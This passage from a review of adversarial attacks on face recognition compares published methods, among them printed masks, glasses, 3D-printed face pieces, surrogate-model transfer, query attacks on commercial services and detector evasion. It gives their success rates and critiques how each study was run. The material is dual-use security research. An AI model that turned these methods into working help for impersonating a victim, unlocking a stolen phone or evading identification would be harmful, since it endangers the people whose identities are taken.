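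The optimised pattern mattered much more for whether the system identified a person at all. The system identified someone only after recognising them in seven out of ten consecutive frames. It failed to identify 29 of the 30 people when they wore the fabric adversarial mask, but no more than five in any of the control masks. If frames were independent, a 30% recognition rate would produce seven matches in ten frames only about 1% of the time, yet the system identified at least 25 of the 30 people in each printed-face mask. The matches must have been clustered, perhaps when the wearer was close to the camera.

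The similarity threshold for a match was 0.38, which gave a false match rate of 1% on faces with digitally added masks. This threshold is lenient, so a stricter system would probably also have failed to recognize people wearing the adversarial mask.

The enrolment photos also affected the comparison, because Zolfi and colleagues enrolled each person with two ordinary photos and two copies with a digitally added mask. In a separate digital test, photos of people in a blue mask had an average similarity of only 0.40, barely above 0.38, when the enrolment photos were all unmasked, and 0.55 when masked copies were added. An ordinary blue mask might therefore have hidden many more people if they had been enrolled only with unmasked photos. The best algorithms in NIST's tests also recognise people in plain masks much better than this network did.

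Zolfi and colleagues later ran the recorded faces through other networks and reported a similar effect, but they did not use those networks in the live system.

### Masks for impersonation

In *RSTAM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a portable photo printer to make an impersonation mask for the area around the eyes. Their program copies this area from one photo of the target, such as one from social media, onto a photo of the attacker. It then alters the copied colours, each by at most 30% of the full brightness range, to increase the similarity to the target. At each step it also randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image so that the result depends less on the peculiarities of one face recognition network.

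The researchers also tested the copied eye area without any optimisation. The table shows how often each version passed for the target in digital tests, on networks the researchers had not used in the design. CelebA-HQ contains celebrity portraits, and CASIA-FaceV5 contains webcam photos of people from Asia.

| Unseen network | CelebA-HQ, copy only | CelebA-HQ, optimised | CASIA-FaceV5, copy only | CASIA-FaceV5, optimised |
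|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 27.4% | 64.2% | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| MobileFace | 48.0% | 63.2% | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| IRSE50 | 54.8% | 91.0% | 89.2% | 98.4% |
| IR152 | 41.2% | 91.8% | 66.4% | 97.6% |

On CelebA-HQ, optimisation clearly helped, but the copy alone passed in 27% to 55% of cases. On CASIA-FaceV5, the copy alone accounted for most of the successes on three of the four networks. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds on LFW, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The same thresholds may produce far more false matches on CASIA-FaceV5, and they report no rate for faces without a mask.

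For commercial services, the researchers report average similarity scores instead of acceptances. On CelebA-HQ, optimisation raised the average from 66 to 75 out of 100 on one service and from 30 to 56 on another. The researchers tested printed masks with only one attacker and one target. Five services gave this pair scores between 64 and 85, but one pair is too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

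*Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents SASMask, a method for making impersonation masks meant to look like patterned fashion masks. It uses style transfer, which redraws one picture with the colours and textures of another. A generator redraws a mask design in the style of a sample image while learning to increase the wearer's similarity to the target. The program tries a mixture of several styles and gradually settles on the one that works best for that target.

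Ten people wore paper versions in front of a camera, and the researchers took ten frames from each person's video, some from the front and some from the side. The researchers had full access to the network, a 50-layer ArcFace model. The table shows the share of frames in which the wearer passed for the target.

| Worn on the face | Frames that passed for the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00% |
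| Surgical mask | 3.00% |
| Fashion masks | 7.25% |
| Masks made with the method of Zolfi and colleagues | 76.75% |
| SASMask | 85.25% |

Ordinary masks rarely led to an impersonation, so the optimised pattern was clearly responsible for most of them. But the 400 frames behind the last figure come from only about 40 short videos, and the threshold appears to have been lenient. In a digital test with 50 targets, 6.1% of photos without a mask were already accepted as the target, about 61,000 times the false match rate in NIST's border-photo tests.

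### Designing a patch on a moving head

Shifting and rotating flat pictures doesn't show how a pattern will look when the wearer turns their head or when the light comes from one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, addressed this with Face3DAdv, a method that reconstructs a 3D face from a single photo, puts the patch on its surface and renders the head in different positions and lighting. It then adjusts the patch to minimise the average loss over these pictures, as in expectation over transformation. For impersonation, the loss is the squared distance between a picture's embedding and the target's.

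The program also favors conditions in which the patch does badly, choosing each with probability proportional to e^loss. If the loss, a squared distance, is 1.5 with the head turned and 0.5 from the front, the program picks the turned view about 2.7 (e^1) times as often. This changed the success rates by at most about two percentage points.

Face3DAdv, which renders the head in 3D when designing the patch, had a larger effect. It was tested in simulated impersonation attacks on CosFace using glasses, with head position varied by up to 15 degrees and changes in lighting. CosFace mistook the wearer for the target in 65% of CelebA-HQ images with Face3DAdv patches, compared with 32% for patches designed with flat transformations. On LFW, the rates were 71% and 60%.

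For a patch shaped like a face mask, the rate on CosFace rose from 47% with an older method to 67% with Face3DAdv. On two networks the researchers had not used in the design, it rose from about 13% to 27–29%.

In the physical test, five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses instead of masks. The success rate on CosFace was 65% when they moved their heads up and down, 69% when they turned from side to side, and 72% when the light varied. An earlier method achieved between 42% and 58%.

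### Searching among plausible faces

Face3DAdv changes only the colours of the patch. A year later, some of the same researchers also optimised the shape in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They call their method AT3D, short for adversarial textured 3D meshes. A mesh is a surface made of small triangles, and it can be 3D-printed.

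One way to design such an object is to move and recolour every corner point of the mesh separately. With 35,709 points, each with three coordinates and three colour values, the program would adjust about 214,000 numbers. The points can easily end up where no real face has them, so that parts of the surface cross or single points stick out.

AT3D instead uses a 3D morphable model, a statistical model of how human faces vary. The model contains an average face and a set of directions in which real faces differ from it:

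shape = average shape + B_id × α + B_exp × β

colour = average colour + B_tex × τ

The program adjusts only 224 coefficients, of which 80 (α) control identity, 64 (β) control expression and 80 (τ) control surface colour. Each column of B_id, B_exp and B_tex gives the change in every point when one coefficient goes up by 1. If a column moves the tip of the nose forward by 2 millimetres and the bridge by 1, a coefficient of 1.5 moves them by 3 and 1.5 millimetres. One coefficient can therefore change a whole nose naturally, but it can't pull out a single point.

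The program begins with the victim's coefficients and the attacker's head position. It renders the chosen part of this face onto the attacker's photo, calculates the similarity to the victim and adjusts the three sets of coefficients in turn for 300 rounds.

Yang and colleagues argue that this search transfers better because it can't exploit the quirks of one network so easily. Any change it makes must resemble a difference between real faces, which every recognition network has to respond to. The table compares the digital impersonation rates of the two searches, using CelebA-HQ photos and a 50-layer surrogate network.

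| Part of the face | Surrogate, mesh search | Surrogate, coefficients | Commercial service, mesh search | Commercial service, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 65.00% | 99.00% | 26.50% | 52.50% |
| Eyes and nose | 97.00% | 100.00% | 71.25% | 88.50% |
| Area of a face mask | 48.75% | 91.25% | 26.50% | 44.25% |

For two of the three shapes, the mesh search did much worse than the coefficient search even on the surrogate, so part of its disadvantage on the service comes from poor search rather than poor transfer. The eyes-and-nose shape is a fairer comparison because both searches almost always succeeded on the surrogate, and the coefficient search still did 17 percentage points better on the service. But with ArcFace as the surrogate and CosFace as the target, the mesh search did slightly better for the same shape, at 83.5% versus 82%.

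Attacks limited to the area an ordinary face mask covers were about half as effective against the service as attacks using the eyes and nose together. This fits the sticker experiments, in which the area around the eyebrows mattered most.

The starting point also made a large difference. In another digital test, the success rate on the service was 41.5% when the program began with the attacker's own face and 84.75% when it began with the victim's. Much of AT3D's success therefore comes from copying the victim's features. Yang and colleagues don't report testing a printed copy without optimisation, so we don't know how much the optimisation added on real devices.

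### Tests on phones and access-control devices

For the physical tests, Yang and colleagues formed 50 attacker-victim pairs. They photographed each volunteer in natural light, designed a piece for the eyes and nose, printed it in resin and stuck it to the volunteer's face. They do not report how many different people took part or how many attempts each pair had.

On three commercial recognition services, the printed pieces raised the average similarity to the victim from 22 to 82, from 8.5 to 84 and from 24 to 75 out of 100. The researchers also sent 50 images to four commercial liveness services, which accepted 46, 48, 41 and 48 of them. These services received only images, so they could not measure depth with their own cameras.

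The devices were a harder test because an attack succeeded only if the device both matched the attacker to the victim and accepted the face as live. Two were phones with colour and depth cameras, and two were access-control systems that also had infrared cameras. The researchers labelled them S-1 to S-4 to avoid identifying the products.

| Device | Pairs tested | Successful impersonations |
|---|---|---|
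| S-1 | 50 | 23 |
| S-2 | 10 | 6 |
| S-3 | 10 | 7 |
| S-4 | 10 | 3 |

On S-1, 33 of the 50 attackers scored above the match threshold, but the liveness check rejected ten of them. With only ten pairs on each of the other devices, the difference between three and seven successes could easily be chance.

The paper does not state which labels belong to the phones. The researchers could enrol victims on S-1 in batches and read the similarity scores, which suggests that it is an access-control system. If so, both phones are among the other three devices, and at least one phone accepted the wrong person in six or more of ten pairs. The researchers also recorded a video of an attacker unlocking a phone. An unlocked phone is much stronger evidence than a high similarity score, although the devices date from 2023 or earlier.

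### What does a mask cost the attacker?

An adversarial fabric mask attracted the least attention when many other people were wearing masks. Zolfi and colleagues say their mask would raise no suspicion, but they did not test this with observers. A guard can also ask someone to take a mask off. Gong and colleagues judged how natural their mask looked with a formula that compares it with an unaltered patterned mask. Their mask scored about 0.92 out of 1, against 0.67 for the method of Zolfi and colleagues, but this score doesn't measure whether a guard would notice the mask.

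A resin piece stuck over the eyes and nose would look suspicious to a guard, so it suits situations where nobody is watching, such as passing through an unattended entrance or unlocking a stolen phone.

Paper and fabric masks are easy to make. Printing on fabric changed the colours somewhat, but the recognition rate in the corridor was only about one percentage point higher than with paper. Designing one SASMask took about three hours on a single graphics card. AT3D required a professional resin printer. Each piece combines one victim's features with the shape of one attacker's face, so a new victim or wearer requires another print.

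Zolfi and colleagues' dodging mask requires no photo of the victim or the wearer. SASMask needs a photo of the target, but the researchers trained it on other people's faces, so it does not have to be redesigned for each wearer. RSTAM and AT3D need one photo of the attacker and one of the victim.

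## Can an attacker succeed without seeing inside the system?

Attacks work much better when the attacker knows the target model. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, digitally added patterned glasses to photos of 100 people and counted how often a 101-layer ArcFace classifier failed to name the right person. The classifier failed on 98% of the photos when they designed the patterns with full knowledge of it, but on only 3% when they designed them using other networks and other training photos.

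A thief with a stolen phone does not have the parameters of its face recognition software. The thief can design a pattern on a surrogate model and hope it also fools the phone, or submit images to the phone and use the results to improve the pattern. Wei and colleagues combined the two methods to search for the pattern and its position together.

### Why do attacks transfer?

Face recognition networks differ in their layers and parameters, but developers train them on similar photos for the same task, so they respond to many of the same features, such as the shape of the eyebrows. A pattern designed on a surrogate network has a fair chance of fooling a second network if it changes the apparent shape of the eyebrows, but it probably won't if it exploits a quirk specific to the surrogate.

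Comparing two networks' gradients shows how much the networks have in common. Suppose the gradients of the similarity score are equally long on the surrogate and the target, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2. A small step along the surrogate's gradient then raises the target's score by only a fifth as much as the surrogate's. If this ratio held throughout the attack, a pattern that raised the surrogate's score by 0.8 would raise the target's by 0.16, and a stranger who started near 0 would stay well below a threshold of 0.37.

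### Ensembles, momentum and random changes

An attacker can minimise the average loss over several surrogate networks, just as they can average it over head positions.

*Sibling-Attack* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a second surrogate helps with digital impersonation. The attack altered whole photos from the LFW dataset, changing each pixel value by at most 40 on a scale of 0 to 255. With one surrogate, IRSE50, 56.5% of the altered photos passed for the target on the commercial service Face++ and 14.2% on Microsoft's. Adding a second surrogate, IR152, raised these rates to 60.4% and 36.5%. But IR152 combined with FaceNet reached only 46.7% and 19.1%, so the choice of surrogates matters as well as their number.

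Momentum carries part of each step over to the next:

v ← μ × v + gradient / (sum of the gradient's absolute values)

The program raises or lowers each pixel's value according to the sign of v. If the scaled gradients for one pixel are 5, −2, 5 and −2, its value goes up, down, up and down without momentum. With μ = 1, v is 5, 3, 8 and 6, so the value goes up every time. Momentum is used in the hope that a direction that persists over many steps is less likely to be specific to the surrogate. The evidence that this helps in face recognition is weak. In 16 comparisons by Li and colleagues, a standard attack did worse with momentum than without it 11 times.

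The program can also alter the photo at random before each step, for example by resizing it. In *RSTAM*, Liu and colleagues used such random changes for their printed eye masks. The program can also blur the gradient, which has a similar effect to averaging over small shifts. For eye shadow, Yin and colleagues used meta-learning, which tests each update on a held-out surrogate, but it added little in their experiments.

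### Patches that look like parts of a face

All these aids still let the program choose any colours. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports two signs that such a search fits the surrogate too closely. Patches transferred better when the otherwise identical search started from the target's face instead of the attacker's. Transfer also improved as the limit on colour changes rose to about 40 brightness levels, but got worse above that.

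Their solution, GenAP (short for generative adversarial patch), restricts the patch to images that a face generator can draw. The program uses StyleGAN2 to draw a face from a list of numbers s, cuts a glasses-shaped piece out of it, pastes the piece onto the attacker's photo x and adjusts s:

minimise over s: ‖f((1 − M) · x + M · h(s)) − f(x_target)‖²

Here h is the generator and M is the mask that marks the glasses. The program can change the drawn eyebrows or eye colour but has little freedom to add noise that isn't found in faces.

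The table shows how often digitally altered CelebA-HQ photos passed for the target. The researchers designed the optimised patches using only ArcFace, and the patches succeeded against it at least 99% of the time. Aliyun is Alibaba's cloud service.

| Glasses-shaped patch | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target's face, not optimised | 37.00% | 30.00% | 24.25% | 9.00% |
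| Optimised with momentum | 31.00% | 23.25% | 12.50% | 4.00% |
| Momentum and random changes | 36.75% | 27.25% | 19.00% | 6.50% |
| The same, starting from the target's face | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.50% |
| GenAP | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.00% |

GenAP raised the success rate on Face++ to 34%, from 19% with momentum and random changes. But just pasting in a piece of the target's face achieved 24%, better than two of the three conventional attacks. On LFW photos, GenAP beat pasting on Face++ by only 3.5 percentage points.

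The best evidence for the idea behind GenAP comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the face generator with one trained on pictures of cars. The car-based patches still fooled ArcFace in 98.5% of cases, but only 9.5% transferred to CosFace, compared with 58% of the face-based patches. Yang and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to 3D shapes in AT3D.

GenAP's performance also depends on the surrogate model. When Xiao and colleagues used FaceNet as the surrogate, GenAP did worse on CelebA-HQ than the conventional search that started from the target's face, except against Aliyun.

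Xiao and colleagues designed GenAP glasses on ArcFace for three different targets and had one volunteer wear printed versions. They then measured the volunteer's average similarity to each target on two other networks, using 100 video frames per target. The averages were 0.27, 0.21 and 0.12 on CosFace and 0.23, 0.25 and 0.33 on FaceNet. They describe this as high transferability, but only one of the six averages would reach 0.30, the threshold given earlier for other recent models at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

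### Borrowing a related task

Li and colleagues added a different kind of surrogate. Their network has a shared first part and then splits into two branches, one for recognising people and the other for describing 18 attributes of the face, such as features of the eyes and nose. The attack tries to make the attacker's photo resemble the target's in both branches:

loss = λ₁ × (1 − identity similarity) + λ₂ × (1 − attribute similarity)

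The gradients from the two branches can change the pixels in different directions. The program therefore takes a few steps using one branch, calculates the other branch's gradients for the images those steps produce, and combines these gradients into the next step.

Describing attributes worked well as the second task. On an unseen 50-layer network, a basic version of the attack succeeded on 98% of LFW photos with this task, but on only 52% when the second task was locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes.

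The researchers also reran earlier attacks on the two commercial services, using IR152 and IRSE50 as surrogates. The table gives the share of 1,000 digital impersonations that succeeded.

| Attack | Face++, CelebA-HQ | Microsoft, CelebA-HQ | Face++, LFW | Microsoft, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat sticker | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Glasses | 4.2% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Eye shadow (Adv-Makeup) | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
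| GenAP | 47.2% | 5.8% | 13.9% | 0.5% |
| Best of four earlier whole-face methods | 58.1% | 28.9% | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| Sibling-Attack | 86.5% | 34.5% | 96.1% | 59.3% |

Sibling-Attack changes the whole photo, so nobody could wear the result. The hat, glasses and eye shadow almost never transferred to Microsoft's service, even without losses from printing. However, Li and colleagues, who ran the comparison, were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully. Yin and colleagues had more success on the same services with their tattoos. Yang and colleagues also had more success, on other services, with 3D prints that began as a copy of the victim's features.

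More recent work relies heavily on image generators. *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and guides it with three surrogates before testing the result on another network. In its tests, the rate at which unaltered photos passed for the target was usually below 6%, but it was 13.6% for CelebA-HQ photos on MobileFace, so some of the successes that other papers report on that network may have needed no attack. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) combines a local recognition network with an inverse model, which draws a face from an embedding. Both methods produce images rather than objects to wear, whereas *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* aims at a wearable patch. It develops the patch without gradients, by trying changes and keeping those that help, and reports that the patch transfers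 from ArcFace to FaceNet.

### Which knowledge helps the attacker most?

Tong and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge of the target. One knew its architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers), and another knew its training photos. When the attacker did not know the architecture, the researchers used an ensemble of four other architectures as the surrogate. The table shows how often digitally added glasses prevented a classifier with 100 names from recognising the wearer.

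| Target network | Knows neither | Knows training photos | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

The researchers conclude that the architecture matters much more than the training data, but their experiment does not cleanly separate the two. For each classifier, they took a published network with trained parameters and trained it further on 15,000 photos of the 100 people. If they built the surrogates the same way, the attacker who knew the architecture also had the target's starting parameters. The attacker who knew the training photos had only the 15,000 from the last stage, not the much larger collection used to train the published network.

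The results therefore suggest that attackers benefit most from having the neural network on which the developer based the target. A company that adapts a public network for its product may give attackers a considerable advantage, even if it keeps its own photos secret.

Tong and colleagues also attacked systems that compare embeddings, with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in 1,000. Glasses designed without knowledge of the target system dodged recognition in 79% of cases on VGGFace and 54% on FaceNet, far more than the 23% and 13% in the table. They take this as a sign that such systems are more vulnerable. But dodging these systems only requires the wearer's score to fall below the threshold, whereas dodging a classifier requires another name to score higher than the wearer's. Ordinary glasses also lower the score somewhat, and the published comparison does not include them.

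A model's resistance to faint changes over the whole photo does not reliably predict its resistance to glasses. Among the five classifiers, VGGFace was the hardest to fool with faint changes when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training photos, but the easiest to fool with glasses. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for face recognition, concentrates on whole-photo changes rather than patches because a patch's position, shape and size affect the results so much.

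### Asking a commercial service for names and scores

Sharif and colleagues also tried a query attack on Face++ in their 2016 paper on the printed glasses. They had trained Face++ on the same ten people as their smaller network. For each photo they submitted, Face++ returned the three most likely names, each with a confidence score.

The attack used particle swarm optimisation. The program starts with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses, called particles, adds each to the attacker's photo and submits the results. It then rates each answer:

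rating = target's rank × (top score / target's score), or 50 if the target is not among the three names

A lower rating is better, and the rating is 1 when the target comes first. If the top score is 60 and the target comes third with 20, the rating is 3 × 60/20 = 9. If the target moves up to second place with 35 against a top score of 50, the rating falls to about 2.9.

In the next round, every particle moves part of the way towards its own best colours and part of the way towards the best colours found by any particle. Suppose a particle's red value for one pixel of a frame is 0.2, the particle's best value is 0.4 and the swarm's best is 0.8. With random weights of 0.2 and 0.5, the value rises by 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.34, to 0.54.

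The program has no guidance while the target's name is missing from all the answers, so it first tries to impersonate someone whose name does appear, starting with the second name on the list. Changing the colours may bring new names into the top three. Once the target appears, the program continues from the frames that produced that answer.

The researchers tested four pairs of people, three times each, and every attempt succeeded.

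| Attacker | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Third author | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Second author | 134 |
| A woman aged 33 | First author | 25 |
| The same woman | Clive Owen | 59 |

An average of 25 queries is exactly one round of 25 particles, so for that pair, one of the random frames apparently worked before the program had improved any of them. The target was the first author, who had worn glasses in the training photos, so any glasses may have helped. The other searches took between two and six rounds.

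This was also an easy test, with ten names and no minimum score. Sharif and colleagues added these glasses in software and did not try to print them. The printed glasses in the same paper fooled different networks, whose parameters the researchers knew.

### Working from accept or reject alone

A deployed system may show no names or scores and simply accept or reject the face. A small change to a rejected photo then usually leads to another rejection, so the attacker does not learn whether the change helped. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, avoid this problem by starting with a photo that the system already accepts. For impersonation, this is the target's own photo. The program then makes it look more and more like the attacker while keeping it accepted:

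1. It creates a random change on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 pixels, altering only about 300 of the grid's 6,075 colour values.
2. It enlarges this change to the full 112 by 112 pixels and adds a small pull towards the attacker's photo.
3. If the new image is closer to the attacker's photo, it submits the image. If the system accepts it, the program keeps it.
4. After each success, it notes which values it had changed and varies them more often in later rounds.
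5. It strengthens the pull if more than a fifth of recent tries succeeded and weakens it if fewer did.

The pull is necessary because a random direction among thousands of pixel values is almost always at right angles to the direction the attacker needs. Dong and colleagues prove that without the pull, the chance of getting closer to the attacker's photo falls at least as fast as one over the square of the number of pixel values.

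The attack has a 100% success rate by design, because it keeps only images that the system accepted. The useful measure is therefore how much the final image still differs from the attacker's photo. The table shows the typical difference per colour value, in brightness levels out of 255, for impersonation on ArcFace. These figures are converted from the mean squared errors that the paper reports for 500 pairs from LFW.

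| Queries per image | Evolutionary attack | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The researchers also attacked a commercial service from Tencent, using ten pairs of photos and up to 10,000 queries. The typical difference was about 13 levels, compared with about 33 for earlier methods. This was eight times as large as the difference on ArcFace after the same number of queries. The service returned a similarity score, and the researchers chose to count a score above 90 as a match.

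This attack suits systems that accept uploaded photos. It is of little use in front of a camera because the final changes cover the whole picture and are smaller than typical printing errors.

### How far can the commercial tests be trusted?

Wang and colleagues list six commercial services that researchers have used to test physical attacks: Face++, Aliyun, Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Baidu and Tencent. A provider can replace its model without renaming the service, so results for "Face++" from 2016, 2021 and 2023 may concern three different networks. On CelebA-HQ, GenAP succeeded against Face++ in 34% of cases in the 2021 paper by Xiao and colleagues and in 47% to 54% in the 2023 paper by Li and colleagues. On LFW, its success rate was 21% in the first paper and about 15% in the second. The two teams used different surrogates and photos, so these figures do not show whether the service became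 safer.

The threshold causes similar problems. Li and colleagues used Face++'s recommended threshold for a false match rate of one in 1,000, but relied on Microsoft's own match decision because that service offered no choice of error rates. The gap between 86.5% on Face++ and 34.5% on Microsoft may therefore come partly from a stricter threshold at Microsoft. An employer or bank that uses Face++ could also choose a stricter threshold than the researchers did.

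Rate limits on queries make testing many faces slow, but they would hardly deter an attacker with one valuable target. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* reports that commercial plans for Face++ start at about three queries per second and that Azure's free tier allows 20 per minute. At three per second, the 134 queries of the hardest 2016 impersonation would take 45 seconds, and the 10,000 queries of Dong and colleagues would take just under an hour. On Azure's free tier, 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours.

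A product built on such a service is harder to query than the service itself, because it may hide the scores, lock after a few failures and accept images only from its own camera. An attacker can avoid some of these limits by buying access to the same cloud service, as Paik and colleagues suggested for master faces, and improving the pattern there. The attacker would still need to know which service and threshold the operator uses.

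Two papers from 2026 retested commercial systems. *Flux-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for altering photos to protect people's privacy, reports high average scores for impersonation on Face++ and Aliyun. But these averages don't measure how many photos passed. If the threshold were 75, an average of 70 could mean that every photo scored 70 and failed, or that half scored 90 and passed while the other half scored 50.

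Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested dodging on an unnamed commercial face recognition camera. They designed patches using ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together and displayed them on a phone held near the mouth. Five volunteers each tried five patches five times, for 125 trials per method. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of trials with smoothed patches and 48% with unsmoothed ones. The researchers had expected smoothing to matter less on a screen than in print, but the smoothed patches still did slightly better.

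Patches from three earlier methods, including Sibling-Attack, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials on the same camera, so part of the effect may come from holding any patterned screen in front of the mouth. Leonenkova and colleagues state that the camera still "correctly detected" people who held up a black, white or random screen, but they give no rates, and the phrase may mean only that the camera found a face. On Face++, their patches lowered average similarity to the volunteer's ordinary photo only to about 0.76 to 0.78, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the earlier methods.

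## Do face detection, alignment and liveness checks stop these attacks?

Most of the experiments so far measured how a recognition network responds to a picture of the wearer's face. A phone or border gate must first find and align the face, and may also run a liveness check. Any of these stages could stop an attack, but an attacker can also target them.

### Hiding a face from the detector

CV Dazzle makeup defeated the Viola-Jones face detector through hand-drawn contrasts. In their 2016 paper, Sharif and colleagues attacked the same detector by calculation. Viola-Jones looks at many small windows of the image and puts each one through a cascade, a series of tests that become more complex. Each test adds up votes from simple features, such as the difference in brightness between neighbouring areas:

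score = Σ voteᵢ, where voteᵢ depends on whether feature i exceeds its threshold bᵢ

A window moves on to the next test only if its score exceeds a threshold T, and it counts as a face only if it passes every test. Suppose the first test has three features, each worth one point, and T is 1.5. An ordinary face scores 3. If an attacker switches off two of the features, the score drops to 1, and the detector discards the window without running the later tests.

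A vote jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient. Sharif and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth curve and looked for the smallest pixel changes that would make the first test fail. This hid 19 of 20 faces from the whole detector. The changes were noticeable, averaging 16 brightness levels per face pixel, summed over the three colours. After adding glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black marks under the eyes and a winter hat to the photos, the researchers hid all 20 faces with changes of only 3 levels.

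All of this was done in software, including adding the accessories. Someone could wear the wig and hat, but a change of 3 levels would probably not survive printing.

Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, attacked a newer detector with printed patches. MTCNN consists of three neural networks. The first scans the image at several sizes through a 12-by-12-pixel window and proposes areas that may contain a face. The second refines these proposals, and the third makes the final decision and locates landmarks such as the eyes. A face 100 pixels wide has to shrink to about an eighth of its size to fit the first network's window, so small details disappear.

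The researchers had full access to MTCNN and attacked only the first network, because the later ones can't examine a face that it never proposes. They minimised

loss = Σ over three image sizes of (face score) + α × TV(p) + β × (amount of black in p)

The three sizes contributed most to finding the face. TV is the smoothness penalty from the glasses attack, and the last term makes the patch look less odd on a white surgical mask. The team designed the patches on photos with different head positions and brightness, then printed them in black and white.

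In videos filmed from close up to far away, MTCNN missed the face much more often with the patches than without them, whether they were on a surgical mask or on bare cheeks. The paper shows these rates only as curves. The patches worked poorly on people whose photos were not used to design them.

There is less evidence about how well such patches work on current detectors. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024), which studies patches placed away from the face, says little research has examined whether they work against face detectors. It argues that these detectors are likely to be difficult targets because they respond to only a small area of the image. Ordinary obstacles do little to prevent detection. In a test described below, MTCNN and RetinaFace, a newer detector, both detected all 201 faces wearing masks.

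Failing to detect a face helps someone who wants to avoid a street camera, but not an impersonator, because a face recognition gate stays closed when it finds no face. Impersonation glasses therefore have to make the system match the wearer to someone else while leaving the face easy to detect.

### What an alignment error does to a patch

Alignment software does not look for attacks. It moves, rotates and scales whatever face it receives, and if it misplaces a landmark, the patch ends up in the wrong position along with the face. When the software uses only the eyes, the scale is

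scale = standard distance between the eyes / measured distance between the eyes

Suppose the standard distance between the eyes is 40 pixels in an image 112 pixels wide. If the software places one eye 2 pixels too far out, it measures 42 pixels and shrinks the face by about 5%, so a spectacle frame that should be 80 pixels wide is only 76. If it places one eye 2 pixels too high, it rotates the face by about 3 degrees, which moves a patch 30 pixels above the eyes about 1.5 pixels sideways. Software that fits five landmarks at once averages out some of the error, so misplacing the tip of the nose by 5 pixels moves the whole face by about 1 pixel.

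Alignment errors can weaken an attack. Wei and colleagues found that patches were less effective when they were shifted from their intended position on the face. An alignment error moves the face and the patch together, so its effect may differ.

Designers of printed patches can allow for small errors. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, a study of adversarial glasses for infrared cameras, Cohen and Sharif shifted the frames by up to 2 pixels, rotated them by up to 2 degrees and resized them by up to 2% during the design. They also used several photos of each wearer, with slightly different head positions and distances. The 5% error in the example is larger than the 2% they allowed for the frames, although the varied photos may help with it. Alignment errors can therefore make an attack less reliable, but they are not a dependable defence.

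### What liveness checks look for

Liveness checks use several kinds of evidence. The table compares what each kind would show for an attacker holding up a photo or screen and for a live person wearing printed glasses.

| Check | What it examines | Photo or screen | Live person in printed glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Traces of printing, or interference patterns from a screen | Traces across the whole face | Traces only on the frame |
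| Motion | Blinking, or a head turn on request | A photo cannot respond, though a video may | The wearer responds normally |
| Depth | The shape of the face | Flat or wrongly curved | A real face |
| Infrared | How the surface reflects infrared light | Unlike skin, and screens may look dark | Real skin around the frame |

Adversarial glasses leave most of the face uncovered, so much of what a liveness check examines is genuine. A check could look for printed paper on the frame, but it would also have to accept people wearing patterned plastic glasses. The 3D-printed pieces in the AT3D experiments covered more of the face and still often passed.

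The international standard for liveness checks covers any presentation to the sensor "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". Adversarial glasses fit this definition, but developers have mostly trained the checks on other attacks. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 public data sets that include depth, infrared or similar images. Most contain only one attack type or a few related ones, such as prints, screens or masks. One of the broadest, HQ-WMCA, also includes glasses, makeup, tattoos and wigs, but its listed attack types do not include optimised patterns.

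The standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates:

attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine faces rejected as attacks / all genuine faces

If a liveness check accepts 5 of 100 photos held up to the camera and rejects 20 of 1,000 genuine users, its APCER is 5% and its BPCER is 2%. A stricter setting lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER. The 5% applies only to photos, and the same check might accept most people wearing adversarial glasses.

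### A face on a T-shirt

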